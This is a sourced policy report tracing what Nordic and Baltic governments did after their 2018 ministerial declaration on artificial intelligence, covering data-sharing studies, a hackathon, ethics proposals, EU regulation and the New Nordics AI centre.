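# What came of the 2018 Nordic-Baltic declaration on artificial intelligence

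## What the governments promised in 2018 and what they first reported

On 14 May 2018 the ministers responsible for digital development in ten Nordic and Baltic governments met in Stockholm and signed a declaration on artificial intelligence (AI), about a page long. They represented Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway, Sweden and the self-governing territories of the Faroe Islands and Åland. The Nordic Council of Ministers published the declaration as *AI in the Nordic-Baltic region*. The ministers agreed on one general aim, to develop and promote AI so that it serves people better, and named seven points on which they would collaborate.

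The Nordic governments cooperate through the Nordic Council of Ministers. It is separate from the Nordic Council, where members of the Nordic parliaments meet and hear ministers account for joint work. The presidency of the Council of Ministers passes between the five Nordic countries each year (Slåtto, Buhl and colleagues, 2020, *Learning for everyone in a digital society*), and Sweden held it in 2018. The Council of Ministers consists of separate councils for different policy areas. The one for digitalisation, MR-DIGITAL, was less than a year old when the ministers signed the declaration. The governments set it up on 22 June 2017 as a temporary council for 2017–2020, to look at digitalisation across sectors and existing councils, according to the Danish government's annual report to parliament on Nordic cooperation (Hansen, 2019, *Redegørelse af 15/3 19 om det nordiske samarbejde 2019*).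 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania take part in MR-DIGITAL, although they are not members of the Nordic Council of Ministers.

### The seven points

First, the ministers promised to improve opportunities for skills training so that more authorities, companies and organisations could use AI. Second, they promised better access to data, which many AI systems need in large amounts, so that AI could improve services to citizens and businesses. Third, they would develop ethical guidelines, standards, principles and values on when and how to use AI. Fourth, they wanted common technical standards for infrastructure, hardware, software and data. These standards were meant to support privacy, security, ease of use and interoperability, which means that systems and datasets from different organisations or countries can work together.

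The remaining three points concerned politics more than technology. The ministers wanted AI to have a prominent place in the Digital Single Market, the EU's programme for a common market in digital goods and services. They promised to avoid unnecessary regulation in a fast-changing field, which a government could do without taking any action. They also said they would use the structure of the Nordic Council of Ministers to organise their collaboration.

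The ministers justified the declaration on economic grounds, writing that widespread use of AI could double long-term growth potential. They took this claim from a 2016 report by the consultancies Accenture and Frontier Economics. They also acknowledged ethical and other risks, and argued that countries able to manage them would have an advantage in international competition.

### What the text lacks

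The declaration took effect on the day it was signed. It has no budget, deadlines or indicators, names no projects, and requires no one to report, so its promises are hard to check. On skills, for example, the ministers did not state how many more authorities or companies should be using AI, or by when, so almost any later training course could count as fulfilment.

Short ministerial declarations are often vague, so it is fairer to compare the 2018 declaration with others of the same period. In April 2017 the digital ministers had adopted *The Nordic-Baltic region: a digital frontrunner*, which had three goals: digital public services that work across borders, more competitive companies, and a stronger digital single market in the region. Like the 2018 declaration, it has no budget or deadlines, but it ends with a section headed "Follow-up". There the ministers asked the Secretary General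 of the Nordic Council of Ministers to help develop a plan identifying relevant initiatives and projects, and asked the Council to propose how individual countries could lead on different issues. Hansen describes the creation of MR-DIGITAL, two months after the 2017 declaration, as part of the follow-up to it.

The 2018 declaration contains no such request. The closest equivalent is its seventh point, on using the Council's structures, which does not say who should do what. The ministers cited the 2017 declaration in their opening lines and may have thought the existing arrangements were enough. But the 2017 text does not mention AI, so any plan made under it would have needed extending to cover AI.

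The second comparison is with *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*, a declaration that 24 EU member states and Norway signed in Brussels on 10 April 2018, five weeks before the Stockholm meeting. Four more countries joined by July, according to the European Commission's *EU Member States sign up to cooperate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The European text is longer and somewhat more specific. Its signatories agreed to cooperate on AI research centres, to help build a network of "Digital Innovation Hubs", and to consider, though not to promise, research and innovation funding for AI "as a matter of priority". Unlike the ministers in Stockholm, they also committed themselves to "a regular assessment of the achievements and progress made", but they did not settle who would carry it out or how often.

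Seven of the ten Nordic-Baltic signatories, all but Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Åland, had already signed the European declaration. Sweden's digital minister, Peter Eriksson, signed it himself. Both texts cover access to public data, skills and ethics. This overlap makes later results harder to trace, because a Danish or Estonian measure on open data after May 2018 would have been consistent with either declaration or with the government's existing plans.

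### Sweden's task of leading the work

On the day of the signing, the Government of Sweden announced in *Sweden to lead AI cooperation in Nordic-Baltic region* that it would take charge of the cooperation, a responsibility the declaration itself had not assigned. Eriksson described the job as "moving the work forward and proposing necessary measures". The announcement listed only four of the declaration's seven points, those on skills, data, ethics and standards.

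*Nordiskt samarbete 2018* (2019), the Swedish government's yearly report to parliament on Nordic cooperation, records that the Nordic ministers for business and innovation decided to set up a Nordic working group on AI on 15 May, the day after the declaration was signed. Sweden's business minister hosted them in Stockholm, at a meeting arranged together with the digital ministers. The decision was evidently coordinated to some degree with the declaration. But because ministers approved the group only a day after the signing, it was probably in preparation well before then, and the Swedish government did not present it as a consequence of the declaration. The group also came under a different council and did not include the Baltic countries.

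The business ministers' work on AI also did not appear quickly in the Danish reports. In March 2019 Hansen, then Denmark's minister for Nordic cooperation, wrote that the business ministers expected to launch initiatives in four areas: sustainable business, health and demography, tourism, and AI. The following year her successor, Jensen (2020), in *Redegørelse af 17/3 20 om det nordiske samarbejde*, reported launches in the first three areas but did not mention AI. The reports are short summaries, so a minister may have left something out.

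Sweden's Agency for Digital Government, DIGG, began work in September 2018. On 2 May 2019 the Swedish government asked it to improve the public sector's ability to publish open data, innovate with data and use AI. These subjects closely match those in the declaration, but the instructions were national. The government told DIGG to take account of Sweden's own AI policy and of work in Sweden and at EU level.

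DIGG delivered the AI part in January 2020, under the title *Främja den offentliga förvaltningens förmåga att använda AI* ("Promoting the public administration's ability to use AI"). It estimated that full use of existing AI technology could be worth about 140 billion kronor a year to the Swedish public sector, roughly 6% of public spending, and it made six proposals:

- a centre of AI expertise
- a platform for collaboration and innovation
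- an AI guide
- legal conditions that make trials easier
- AI training for particular professions and roles
- a national data strategy

All six were for the Swedish administration. DIGG collected advice from abroad, including from other Nordic countries. Kristinn R. Thórisson, director of the Icelandic AI institute IIIM, sat on its twelve-member advisory group, and its staff made study visits to Finland, Britain, the United States and Canada. But DIGG's assignment did not include proposing measures to the other nine governments.

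The ministers in Stockholm had promised better access to data, and Sweden's did improve, but the declaration need not have been the cause. In its final report, *Uppdrag att öka den offentliga förvaltningens förmåga att tillgängliggöra öppna data* (2021), DIGG stated that the number of datasets on Sweden's national data portal had grown from 1,829 to 7,029. Sweden had also climbed from 23rd to 16th place in the EU's yearly ranking of open data. DIGG traced the work to the government's 2019 assignment and gave as background Sweden's rank of 31st out of 32 countries in an OECD index of open government data, which could by itself explain the effort.

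### The first accounts to parliamentarians

The Nordic Council heard its first account of the AI work on 31 October 2018, five and a half months after the signing. Anne Berner, Finland's minister for Nordic cooperation, presented three priorities for MR-DIGITAL: electronic identification, 5G mobile networks and AI.

Berner gave a definite goal for electronic identification, which was to let people use their national digital ID with, say, a pension fund, a university or a bank in a neighbouring country. Berner said that the technical solutions existed and the rest was a matter of trust and political will. For 5G there was an action plan, which the Nordic prime ministers were due to receive that same day, and Berner set out next steps such as securing radio spectrum for tests. There was no comparable goal or plan for AI. Berner said that the region had an interest in joining a fast-moving development,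 exchanging experience, and cooperating on ethical and legal problems, including privacy protection. Berner ended the speech by looking forward to returning with "more concrete results" on digital cooperation as a whole.

The 5G work weakens the argument that five months is too short a time to judge. The prime ministers signed their declaration of intent on 5G on 23 May 2018, nine days after the AI declaration, and the same council, MR-DIGITAL, was responsible for following up both. The Government of Sweden reported that the prime ministers had instructed MR-DIGITAL to draw up a 5G action plan and carry it out, and the plan was ready by the end of October. No one had given MR-DIGITAL a comparable instruction on AI. 5G is easier to plan for, since governments control the spectrum, while "AI" covers many technologies in many sectors, but the request for a plan also seems to have mattered.

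The governments' reports to their own parliaments in March 2019 add no AI results from MR-DIGITAL. In the Swedish report, the only AI item under digitalisation is the adoption of the declaration, which the government calls an *avsiktsförklaring*, a declaration of intent. The same passage mentions a working project on electronic identification, NOBID. In the Danish report, Hansen wrote that MR-DIGITAL had focused on following up the AI declaration and that its activities took place within the framework of EU initiatives, but gave no example of what it had done. The format allowed for specific results, since Hansen also reported that the council working on cross-border obstacles had solved 14 of them in 2018, and described several. The Danish government expected an evaluation of MR-DIGITAL's role and results before the countries decided whether to continue it.

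Berner's promise was due to be fulfilled a year later. On 30 October 2019 Sigurður Ingi Jóhannsson, Iceland's minister for Nordic cooperation, gave the Nordic Council its second account and named electronic identification among the most notable results. The account now also included something concrete on AI, a study by MR-DIGITAL and the Council of Ministers' analysis and statistics unit of how selected Nordic municipalities were using it. *Nordic municipalities’ work with artificial intelligence* (2019) describes chatbots that answer residents' questions, algorithms that predict leaks in water and sewage pipes, and trials of systems to advise case officers. It also considers how such uses might affect trust in public administration and recommends ways for municipalities to work together.

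This appears to be the first finished AI work that a minister, speaking to the Nordic Council, credited to MR-DIGITAL. The result is modest, since the municipalities had started using AI on their own and the researchers described what they found. Jóhannsson did not present the study as follow-up to the 2018 declaration, though it came from the council whose ministers had signed the declaration, and its recommendations concern the kind of collaboration those ministers had in mind.

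There was less progress to report on skills, the first of the seven points. In early 2020 Slåtto and colleagues, who were advising a Nordic network for adult learning, reviewed Nordic policy on digitalisation and noted that MR-DIGITAL had started a number of projects, but none specifically about education or adult learning.

By then the ministers' attention had moved away from AI. In the section on MR-DIGITAL in the Danish report of March 2020, Jensen discussed electronic identification, a new programme for cross-border digital services, and a ministerial declaration planned for 2021–2024, but did not mention AI. The Danish government expected the declaration to cover data sharing, the green transition, trust and digital inclusion. Data sharing thus remained on the agenda, and in the same year the Nordic Council of Ministers (2020) published a study of the data that Nordic public authorities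 hold.

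## Data sharing and technical standards, 2019–2025

The best-documented link between the declaration and a project begins with a 2020 study of public data, *Nordic cooperation on data to boost the development of solutions with artificial intelligence*. Rambøll Management Consulting and Research Institutes of Sweden wrote the study, and the Nordic Council of Ministers (2020) published it. The consultants cited the 2018 declaration as the governments' agreement to cooperate closely on AI. They hoped their recommendations would give the Council's working group on AI and access to data a starting point.

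It is not clear which group this was. According to *International cooperation*, a chapter of a 2021 Norwegian government white paper, the governments formed a Nordic-Baltic working group on AI and data sharing because they thought the Nordic countries could gain by acting together on data sharing. The chapter does not mention the AI declaration as a reason. However, Rambøll's recommendations were due to go before the Nordic business ministers on 1 September 2020, and those ministers had their own, purely Nordic group on AI. The study may have served either group, or the two may have been the same group.

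### How the consultants ranked 25 datasets

The consultants wanted to know which government datasets would be most useful to companies developing AI. They began with desk research and interviews, dropped datasets that existed in only one or two countries or that businesses seemed unlikely to want, and kept 25. They scored each on five criteria:

- AI-relevance: the size, structure and quality of the data, including whether sensors collect them and whether they carry labels that an AI system can learn from
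- barriers: legal problems, the cost of publishing and maintaining the data, and lost income where an agency sells them
- societal value: how many of twelve goals, such as health or energy efficiency, the data could serve
- value for businesses: the commercial value of that type of data, its geographical scope, and how long an agency has collected it and will go on doing so
- cross-Nordic value: whether similar data exist in the other countries and become more useful when combined

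The consultants converted each score to a scale from 0 to 100 and combined the five into a weighted total. Value for businesses had the most weight. Cross-Nordic value and barriers came next, with equal weight, followed by societal value and then AI-relevance, which the consultants had already used to select the datasets. They called the weighting "ultimately a political decision".

Six datasets reached the top grade: groundwater (85%), weather (84%), road-camera photos (82%), traffic events and roadworks (81%), aggregated energy data (78%) and companies' stock exchange announcements (75%). The consultants saw no obvious legal obstacle to publishing them and expected the cost to be low. Health registers scored lower. The Danish Biobank Register, which covers 25.3 million biological samples, received 62%, partly because its raw data are highly sensitive.

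The ranking is less precise than the percentages suggest. The consultants scored each dataset in one country and assumed that its counterparts elsewhere were similar, and they designed their method to work without access to the data. Business value, the criterion with the most weight, also did little to distinguish the datasets, since 20 of the 25 got the highest grade for it.

### Groundwater as an example

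The consultants gave the Geological Survey of Sweden's groundwater data 79 points for AI-relevance, 46 for societal value, 100 for business value, 91 for cross-Nordic value and 0 for barriers, where lower is better. With the barrier score reversed to 100, the weighted total was 85. Groundwater datasets have millions of entries, many going back to the 1970s. EU monitoring rules make them fairly comparable between countries, and they raise no privacy problems.

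The consultants then compared how the five Nordic countries published one part of these data, on drinking water quality. Finland, Norway and Sweden already let companies retrieve the data automatically through an API and provided machine-readable metadata describing what the datasets contained. Denmark kept its data in an accessible database but offered neither, and Iceland had not published its data. The consultants recommended that Denmark add both, that Iceland publish its data with both, and that the other three countries make their data easier to find and describe them better in English.

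Road cameras also raised a legal problem because the countries interpreted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, differently. Denmark did not let re-users save old images, while Finland made the previous 24 hours available. Norway required re-users to contact the road agency if people or number plates were recognisable. The consultants suggested a common Nordic framework and funding for software that blurs people and number plates.

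Ten barriers were identified across the 25 datasets. Four concerned national policy: agencies gave publication low priority, the data often did not suit AI, the market was too small to attract companies, and many valuable datasets contained sensitive personal information. The bodies that collected data often lacked an overview of what they had and doubted its quality, and publishing took time and money. Companies did not know which data existed or what AI systems the public sector might buy, and descriptions of the data were often missing or written only in the national language.

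The consultants proposed eight joint Nordic actions in response and ranked them by feasibility and expected impact. Cross-Nordic hackathons, short events where teams build prototypes from public data, ranked first. The consultants also proposed a working group on data standards, projects on publishing sensitive data lawfully, and funding to open the groundwater and road-camera data.

### Nordic Innovation's AI and Data programme

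The business ministers recommended a hackathon at their September 2020 meeting, according to Nordic Innovation's *Rambøll and Happy42 Awarded Contract for Planning and Executing a Nordic AI*. Nordic Innovation, the Council of Ministers' business development agency in Oslo, organised it as part of a programme for 2021–2024. Nordic Innovation's *AI and Data* describes the programme as one of eight initiatives that the five Nordic ministers of trade and industry launched. The programme had three parts: making public datasets available across the Nordic countries, building companies' capabilities, and automating the exchange of business data through the Nordic Smart Government project.

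In *AI and Data programme*, Sunnanmark (2022), an adviser at the agency, cited the 2018 declaration when presenting the programme's potential, repeated the declaration's claim about growth, and listed Rambøll's eight actions as recommendations. Documents therefore connect the declaration to the study and the study to the programme, but the connection to the declaration consists of citations. The programme's mandate came from the business ministers rather than from MR-DIGITAL, and its stated purpose was to support the Nordic vision of becoming the world's most sustainable and integrated region by 2030. These ministers had begun their own work on AI in 2018, so they might well have launched something similar without the declaration.

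Rambøll, which had recommended hackathons, beat eleven other bidders for the contract to run this one with the firm Happy42. More than 140 people took part in Copenhagen, Stockholm and online on 18–19 March 2022. The organisers gave them data on road cameras, weather, traffic events, roadworks and air quality. The teams used more than 15 data sources to build more than 15 solutions for freight, traffic flow, green transport and road safety (Nordic Innovation's *Hackathon Highlighted The Need For Nordic Coherence On Public Data*). The winning team, "Just in Time", used road data to improve freight routes and travel times (Nordic Innovation's *Winner of the Nordic AI & Open Data Hackathon 2022* (2022)). There is no evidence that any of the solutions came into regular use.

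The organisers also wanted to expose obstacles, and they found two. People without a national ID or login could not access some public data, and structures, formats and variables differed so much between countries that it was hard to assemble a Nordic overview. Rambøll had already noted in 2020 that Norway and Sweden required a login for road-camera data, and had described the lack of standard formats as a barrier. Nearly four years after the ministers promised better access to data and common standards, both problems still hindered a two-day event that used some of the region's most accessible datasets.

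Nordic Innovation also commissioned the consultancy EY to map who was working on AI and data in the five Nordic countries, what they did well and what joint measures might help. Nordic Innovation's *The Nordic AI and data ecosystem* sets out the assignment, and Sunnanmark summarised the results in May 2022, shortly before the report was due. EY judged the countries largely similar but saw a particular strength in each:

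- Denmark: AI in the public sector
- Finland: education and research
- Iceland: favourable policies
- Norway: a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI under a regulator's guidance
- Sweden: innovation in private companies

EY found that small companies struggled to manage data and that many organisations could not turn AI pilots into working systems, partly because their leaders understood AI poorly. Complex regulation also gave large international companies an advantage. EY's first recommendation, to share and use national datasets more, was close to Rambøll's advice two years earlier.

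The programme's most developed results came from Nordic Smart Government, which the Nordic business registers began in 2016, two years before the declaration. The project aimed to let companies' business data flow automatically, with their consent, between accounting systems, authorities and countries. In the final report from the Nordic Council of Ministers (2024), the participating agencies presented a common vocabulary for financial statements and a common API for basic company data, so that a developer could connect to one interface instead of five. They had also shown in pilots that accounting systems in different Nordic countries could exchange electronic invoices. No other Nordic project came closer to the interoperability promised in the declaration, although companies could not yet buy most of these solutions. The agencies had no mandate to regulate, and they acknowledged that system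 suppliers still had to adopt the solutions.

The agencies counted six of their eight milestones as achieved. They had wanted 80% of the region's invoices to be digital by 2024, but only Finland, at 93%, was clearly above that level, while Sweden and Denmark were below 60%. They expected to exceed their target of saving small and medium-sized companies €500 million by 2025. But that forecast included €400 million a year from new Danish legislation, so it is weak evidence of how much the Nordic project itself saved.

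Nordic Innovation's public summaries include no comparable account of AI and Data as a whole, and the programme page gives no budget. *Programs 2025-2027* lists the programme as completed, with some projects from the period still active, and names data sharing among the agency's next priorities. The agency's presentation of its *Annual Report 2024* highlights health data and a new Nordic-Baltic AI centre but gives no closing figures for AI and Data. DevelopmentAid's grants listing, *Call For Proposals* (2024), shows that Nordic Innovation offered up to €553,285 for work on ethical AI and patient records, though that money may have come from the agency's separate health programme.

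### Digital North 2.0 and the missing group on formats

On 1 October 2020, the ministers for digital development adopted Digital North 2.0, a declaration that set goals for 2021–2024, including on data. According to the Nordic Council of Ministers' *Towards a green digital future together* (2020), they wanted a common area for cross-border digital services, green growth through data-driven innovation, and Nordic-Baltic leadership in the EU and beyond. The green growth goal included "efficient sharing and re-use of data". VARAM (2020), the Latvian ministry that joined the declaration, spoke of creating a single data environment.

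None of the three overall goals of Digital North 2.0 mentions AI. The Nordic Council of Ministers' *Nordic-Baltic co-operation on digitalisation* traces Digital North 2.0 to the 2017 declaration, not to the 2018 declaration on AI.

Rambøll had proposed a working group to collect good examples of open-data publishing and tell public bodies which standards and formats to use. There is no evidence that the governments set one up. The nearest equivalent is NoBaReg, a working group on EU regulation that began in 2022 with money from the Nordic Council of Ministers. The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Nordic-Baltic Working Group on EU Regulation* lists contacts in all ten governments that signed the 2018 declaration. NoBaReg's members compare ways to implement EU laws on data, but they do not choose formats.

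NoBaReg also has little authority. According to its *Annotated agenda* (2023), it belongs to MR-DIGITAL's area but works as a "network group", without the fixed mandate of an ordinary project. Its members discussed their countries' different approaches to penalties under EU data law and recognised that alignment was difficult without a formal mandate (*Annotated agenda*, 2024).

By June 2025, EU rules on "high-value datasets" had made data easier to find and use, according to NoBaReg's *Annotated agenda* (2025) from the meeting in Gdańsk. But problems remained in aligning two metadata standards, ISO 19115 for geographical data and DCAT for data catalogues. Five years earlier, Rambøll had recommended guidance on the European version of DCAT.

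EU law also explains this progress better than the 2018 declaration does. The Open Data Directive of June 2019 provided for a list of high-value datasets that public bodies must offer free of charge, in machine-readable form and through APIs. Kugeler and Pilar (2022), writing in April, expected the EU to adopt the list later that year. Greek GEO's *Digital Landscape Evolution* gives the list's six fields as geospatial data, earth observation and environment, meteorology, statistics, companies, and mobility. Rambøll classifies all six of its top-ranked datasets within these fields, although the EU does not necessarily list each one. Its study also drew on the Nordic governments' lists of candidates for the EU scheme.

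NoBaReg's members said that in some countries the directive had mainly reinforced what authorities already did. National decisions also mattered. Denmark had already compensated its meteorological institute for lost income so that it could release weather data in 2020–2022, so Rambøll did not examine weather more closely.

Work on digital identity has had firmer deadlines. In November 2025, the ministers promised a common Nordic-Baltic certification scheme for the EU's digital identity wallets by the end of 2026 (Nordic Council of Ministers, *Declaration from the Nordic and Baltic Ministers of Digitalisation*, 2025). The deadline comes from an EU regulation that requires every member state to provide a certified wallet by 24 December 2026. This work continues the 2017 agenda on cross-border services and might eventually ease the login problem from the hackathon, if authorities accept the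 wallets for access to data.

### What became of the eight actions

Sunnanmark's 2022 list of Rambøll's eight actions has "data events" instead of "hackathons", and refers only to "public data" where Rambøll proposed opening up groundwater and road-camera data. That proposal had been the easiest to check because it was the only one that named particular datasets. The table therefore uses Rambøll's 2020 wording. "No evidence found" in the table does not rule out work that left no public trace.

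| Action proposed in 2020 | What is known to have been done |
|---|---|
| Arrange cross-Nordic hackathons | One, in March 2022 |
| Collect and showcase examples of the value of public data | Partly, through the hackathon; no evidence found of the proposed Nordic case bank |
| Fund an overview of the datasets companies use and want | No evidence found; EY mapped organisations and needs, not demand for datasets |
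| Set up a working group on open-data standards and formats | No evidence found; NoBaReg deals with EU data law |
| Fund projects on publishing sensitive data lawfully | No evidence found; the 2024 call on patient records is related |
| Fund better access to groundwater and road-camera data | No evidence found; hackathon teams had access to road-camera data |
| Promote the national open-data portals | No evidence found |
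| Collect good examples of data governance and management | No evidence found of a dedicated collection; EY looked for best practice in national AI and data initiatives |

Most of the funded work on data left out Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, although all three had signed the declaration. Rambøll assessed only Nordic datasets and consulted only Nordic organisations, and EY's mapping and Nordic Smart Government covered only the five Nordic countries. The AI and Data programme came from the business ministers' cooperation, which is purely Nordic. Through MR-DIGITAL, the Baltic states did take part in Digital North 2.0, NoBaReg and the work on digital identity, and their organisations could apply for the 2024 grant on patient records.

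## Ethics, skills and a joint AI centre, 2022–2026

There is no sign that the ministers issued the common ethical guidelines on AI that they promised in 2018. The digital ministers' joint statements after 2021 concern other subjects. The Nordic Council of Ministers' *Common statement on the importance of cooperation on digital security* responded to the war in Ukraine, and its *Declaration from the Nordic and Baltic ministers of digitalisation on cross-border identity* addressed the problem of recognising the same person in different countries' registers. The ministers' November 2024 statement was about subsea cables, and their November 2025 statement was about digital identity wallets.

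People who would probably have known about any unpublished guidelines from the governments later spoke as if there were none. In 2024 Nordic Innovation's *Urgent call for Nordic collaboration on ethical AI and data management*, which presented an expert group's advice, credited Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden with national strategies that emphasised ethics, but added that "a unified Nordic approach is lacking". That August, the organisers of a regional forum on AI proposed codes of conduct as a new initiative. Two years later, in an interview for GRIP's *Turning Nordic-Baltic AI collaboration into action*, a leader of the joint Nordic-Baltic AI centre described a Nordic approach to responsible AI as something still to be worked out.

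### Five recommendations from an expert group

In Oslo on 31 October 2023, the five Nordic prime ministers signed a declaration on digital resilience. According to *Nordic digital resilience* (Prime Minister's Office of Iceland, 2023), they asked the Ministers for Nordic Cooperation to improve the tracking of AI in disinformation campaigns and to consider setting up a Nordic task force for this.

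In the same year Nordic Innovation formed the Nordic Ethical AI Expert Group, with 23 members. Most worked for companies, including Novo Nordisk, H&M and the games developer King. Others came from universities, standards bodies and civil society, but none represented a Baltic organisation. The group's advice appeared in early 2024, and Nordic Innovation's *Nordic AI experts launch five recommendations for ethical AI* lists the proposals:

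- a joint Nordic strategy for ethical and responsible AI
- a Nordic centre for ethical and responsible AI, with a focus on innovation
- promotion and coordination of large language models for Nordic languages
- a skilled workforce and a competent society
- more transparency about the environmental sustainability of AI

A joint strategy would have come closest to fulfilling the 2018 promise on ethics, but there is no evidence that the governments adopted one. Svein Berg, Nordic Innovation's managing director, seems to have expected much of the follow-up to happen nationally. Four of the five Nordic countries were updating their own strategies in 2024, and he hoped the recommendations would serve as a roadmap for them.

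Berg and a colleague, Olivia Rekman, said in Nordic Labour Journal's *Develop a Nordic AI strategy or get overtaken by multinationals* that the centre could begin as a virtual organisation. It would connect experts and politicians and help companies use AI, but would not do research or compete with national bodies. Rekman named competence and access to talent as obvious barriers, and the group wanted AI and ethics included in education.

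This group has only a weak, indirect link to the 2018 declaration. Nordic Innovation's press release refers to the prime ministers' declaration of 2023 and does not mention the earlier one. However, the agency files the release under "AI and Data", the name of the programme whose adviser had cited the 2018 text.

### The Copenhagen forum

The experts' proposals reached ministers on 30 August 2024, when more than 100 leaders from governments, companies, universities and foundations met at Christiansborg, the seat of the Danish parliament. The organisers included DI Digital, which represents Danish technology companies, and Digital Dogme, a Danish organisation for digital skills. They published the outcome as *AI Vision for the Nordic region* (Nordic-Baltic High-Level Forum on AI Readiness, 2024). Ministers took part in the discussions, but the organisers alone were responsible for the recommendations.

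The organisers wanted the region to lead the world by 2030 in "adopting AI at scale". Their three main proposals were a Nordic centre, a knowledge hub for AI skills, and a repeat of the forum. The skills hub would track supply and demand for AI skills, study AI's effect on the labour market, and publish a yearly report. There is no evidence that anyone set up the hub.

In the spring, the expert group had asked for a centre for "ethical and responsible AI". The organisers now called it the "Nordic Center for Applied AI", with the task of increasing AI use and attracting investment. They still included ethics in one of their more specific proposals, which was for public and private organisations to jointly write codes of conduct for AI, with guidance on responsible use, environmental impact and AI literacy. This was again only a proposal, close to what the ministers had promised in Stockholm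 six years earlier.

On 8 November 2024 the digital ministers met in Stockholm and continued discussing the centre. They expected it to share knowledge, connect companies, and promote "regulatory harmonisation and the application of common principles", according to Latvia's Ministry of Smart Administration and Regional Development. Their formal agreement that month, however, was on the security of undersea communication cables, as described in the Government Offices of Sweden's *Enhanced Nordic-Baltic cooperation on security for critical subsea infrastructure* (2024).

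### AI and skills in the programme for 2025–2030

The forum's organisers had hoped to influence the Council of Ministers' digital strategy for 2025–2030, but MR-DIGITAL approved its programme on 20 September 2024, only three weeks after the forum. None of the three overall goals in the Nordic Council of Ministers' *Nordic-Baltic Co-operation Programme for Digitalisation 2025–2030* (2024) mentions AI. They concern the digital and green transition, a secure and connected region, and digitalisation that includes everyone.

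The ministers discussed AI as one of the trends that would affect their work. They expected it to bring growth and more efficient services, but also saw risks of algorithmic bias and disinformation. They called it "key to the digital transformation" but set no separate goal for it.

The ministers were less specific about skills than in 2018, when they had promised training in the use of AI. The new programme mainly aims to build general digital competence by helping people who risk being left behind, improving their judgement online and teaching basic cybersecurity. The ministers also warned that the region could face skills shortages without targeted investment.

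Some cooperation on AI education has come from universities. According to HIIT's *National Academic AI Centers in the Nordics Formalize Collaboration*, the Nordic countries' academic AI centres formed a partnership for research, education and innovation. The partnership fits the 2018 promise well, but there is no sign that the ministers initiated it.

### From avoiding regulation to applying it

The EU adopted binding rules on AI while the region's governments were discussing voluntary principles. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. National authorities enforce most of it, and the EU's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Roschier's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Bans on certain AI practices took effect in February 2025. The accounting firm BDO's guide, *EU AI Act*, gives 2 August 2026 as the date for transparency duties.

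The Act removed much of the need for common ethical guidelines by settling in law some of the questions the ministers had wanted them to answer. Guidelines could still cover what the law leaves open, such as whether a lawful system is a sensible use of public money. They could also help to bridge legal differences within the region, since Norway and Iceland adopt EU market rules through a separate agreement and the Faroe Islands are outside both the EU and that agreement. But a government with limited staff had good reason to work on the binding rules first.

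The promise to avoid unnecessary regulation also changed. Once the EU had legislated, the member states could no longer choose to leave AI unregulated and had to decide how to apply the law. In the 2025–2030 programme, the ministers wrote that differences in how countries implement digital rules create barriers within the region, and they promised to work for harmonised implementation. The forum's organisers wanted the same for the AI Act, with clear guidance for small companies. They were still concerned about regulation, warning that extensive rules could slow the spread of AI and add to companies' paperwork.

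At a workshop in Copenhagen in November 2025, the Nordic-Baltic working group on EU regulation (NoBaReg) explained that governments need to coordinate even when an EU regulation has the same text everywhere, because each country still decides which authority will enforce it and what fines to impose.

At the group's meeting in April 2025, members compared their progress in choosing an authority for the Data Act, the EU law on access to and sharing of data, and the countries were at very different stages. Finland expected to send a bill to parliament within weeks. Lithuania was considering three options, and Latvia had eight authorities in discussions but no decision. Sweden had started an inquiry, but its mandate did not cover the question, and Norway had not begun internal discussions. The members do not seem to have worked towards a common model.

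By then AI had become a side issue for the group, which noted in its April agenda that AI was "no longer part of NoBaReg's current mandate". The members nevertheless began with a report from a Lisbon meeting on supervision under the AI Act. That meeting had covered prohibited practices, general-purpose models and regulatory sandboxes. They also considered whether to adapt a training exercise, in which officials practise responding to an AI incident, for use with other EU laws. Estonia had asked about coordinating sandboxes, and two members of the group agreed to arrange a meeting and look for support, perhaps from the Nordic Council of Ministers.

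The same meeting touched on the 2018 promise of common technical standards. A Danish official reported on the European committee writing standards for the Data Act. Companies that follow such standards can presume that they comply with the law, so the details matter. Large companies had considerable influence on the committee, and Microsoft had submitted extensive requests for changes. Taking part cost an estimated 25,000 Danish kroner. Coordination among the Nordic and Baltic countries was limited.

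NoBaReg had a budget of about one million kroner (some €134,000) for activities until October 2026. Its members considered spending part of it on the AI Act's overlap with the GDPR and EU data laws. By November 2025 they also had to keep track of the Digital Omnibus, a European Commission package to simplify digital legislation. One part would adjust the AI Act, and another would move most of the Open Data Directive into the Data Act, so governments would have to amend national laws again.

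### New Nordics AI

The joint centre is the most substantial AI project that the Nordic and Baltic governments have supported since 2018. In GRIP's *New Nordics AI brings innovation to the Nordic-Baltic AI cooperation*, Cecilia Leveaux, an adviser at the Nordic Council of Ministers, traced it to the expert group's recommendation. Nordic Innovation launched a pilot project at the 2024 forum, and its report *Laying the Foundation for a Nordic and Baltic AI Center* gives the same origin. Leveaux said the catalyst was AI's rapid development, together with demand from businesses, universities and the public sector. Neither account traces the centre to the 2018 declaration.

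In January 2025 the Council of Ministers planned to contribute five million kroner a year for three years. By June it had granted 30 million, twice the planned total, according to AI Sweden's *Mikael Ljungblom appointed interim Managing Director for New Nordics AI* (2025). The grant, about €4 million over three years, is modest for a centre meant to serve eight countries.

New Nordics AI opened in Helsinki on 22 October 2025, with its main secretariat in Stockholm. Five national organisations founded it: AI Sweden, AI Finland, Digital Dogme, the Norwegian technology association TEK Norge, and Almannarómur, Iceland's centre for language technology. New Nordics AI's press release, *Nordic-Baltic AI Center to catalyze rapid uptake of AI across the region* (2025), also names Google and Microsoft as funders but does not give amounts. A year earlier, Rekman had warned that companies such as Microsoft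 would set the agenda if the region did not invest in educating its own workforce. The funding does not prove that these companies influence the centre, but it would be useful to know the size and terms of their contributions because the centre also helps to develop policy proposals and represent the region in the EU.

The centre began with two interim directors, Mikael Ljungblom of AI Sweden and Iida Lähdemäki of AI Finland, while it looked for a permanent director. When GRIP interviewed the centre's leaders in 2026, Lähdemäki was still an interim co-lead, now with Gísli Ragnar Guðmundsson of Almannarómur. Katrín Jakobsdóttir, a former prime minister of Iceland, chaired the board.

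By the time of that interview, the centre had mapped the region's AI start-ups and the funding available to them, which is the clearest finished piece of work that either leader described. Guðmundsson wanted to map each country's whole AI sector next and assess how dependent the region was on others.

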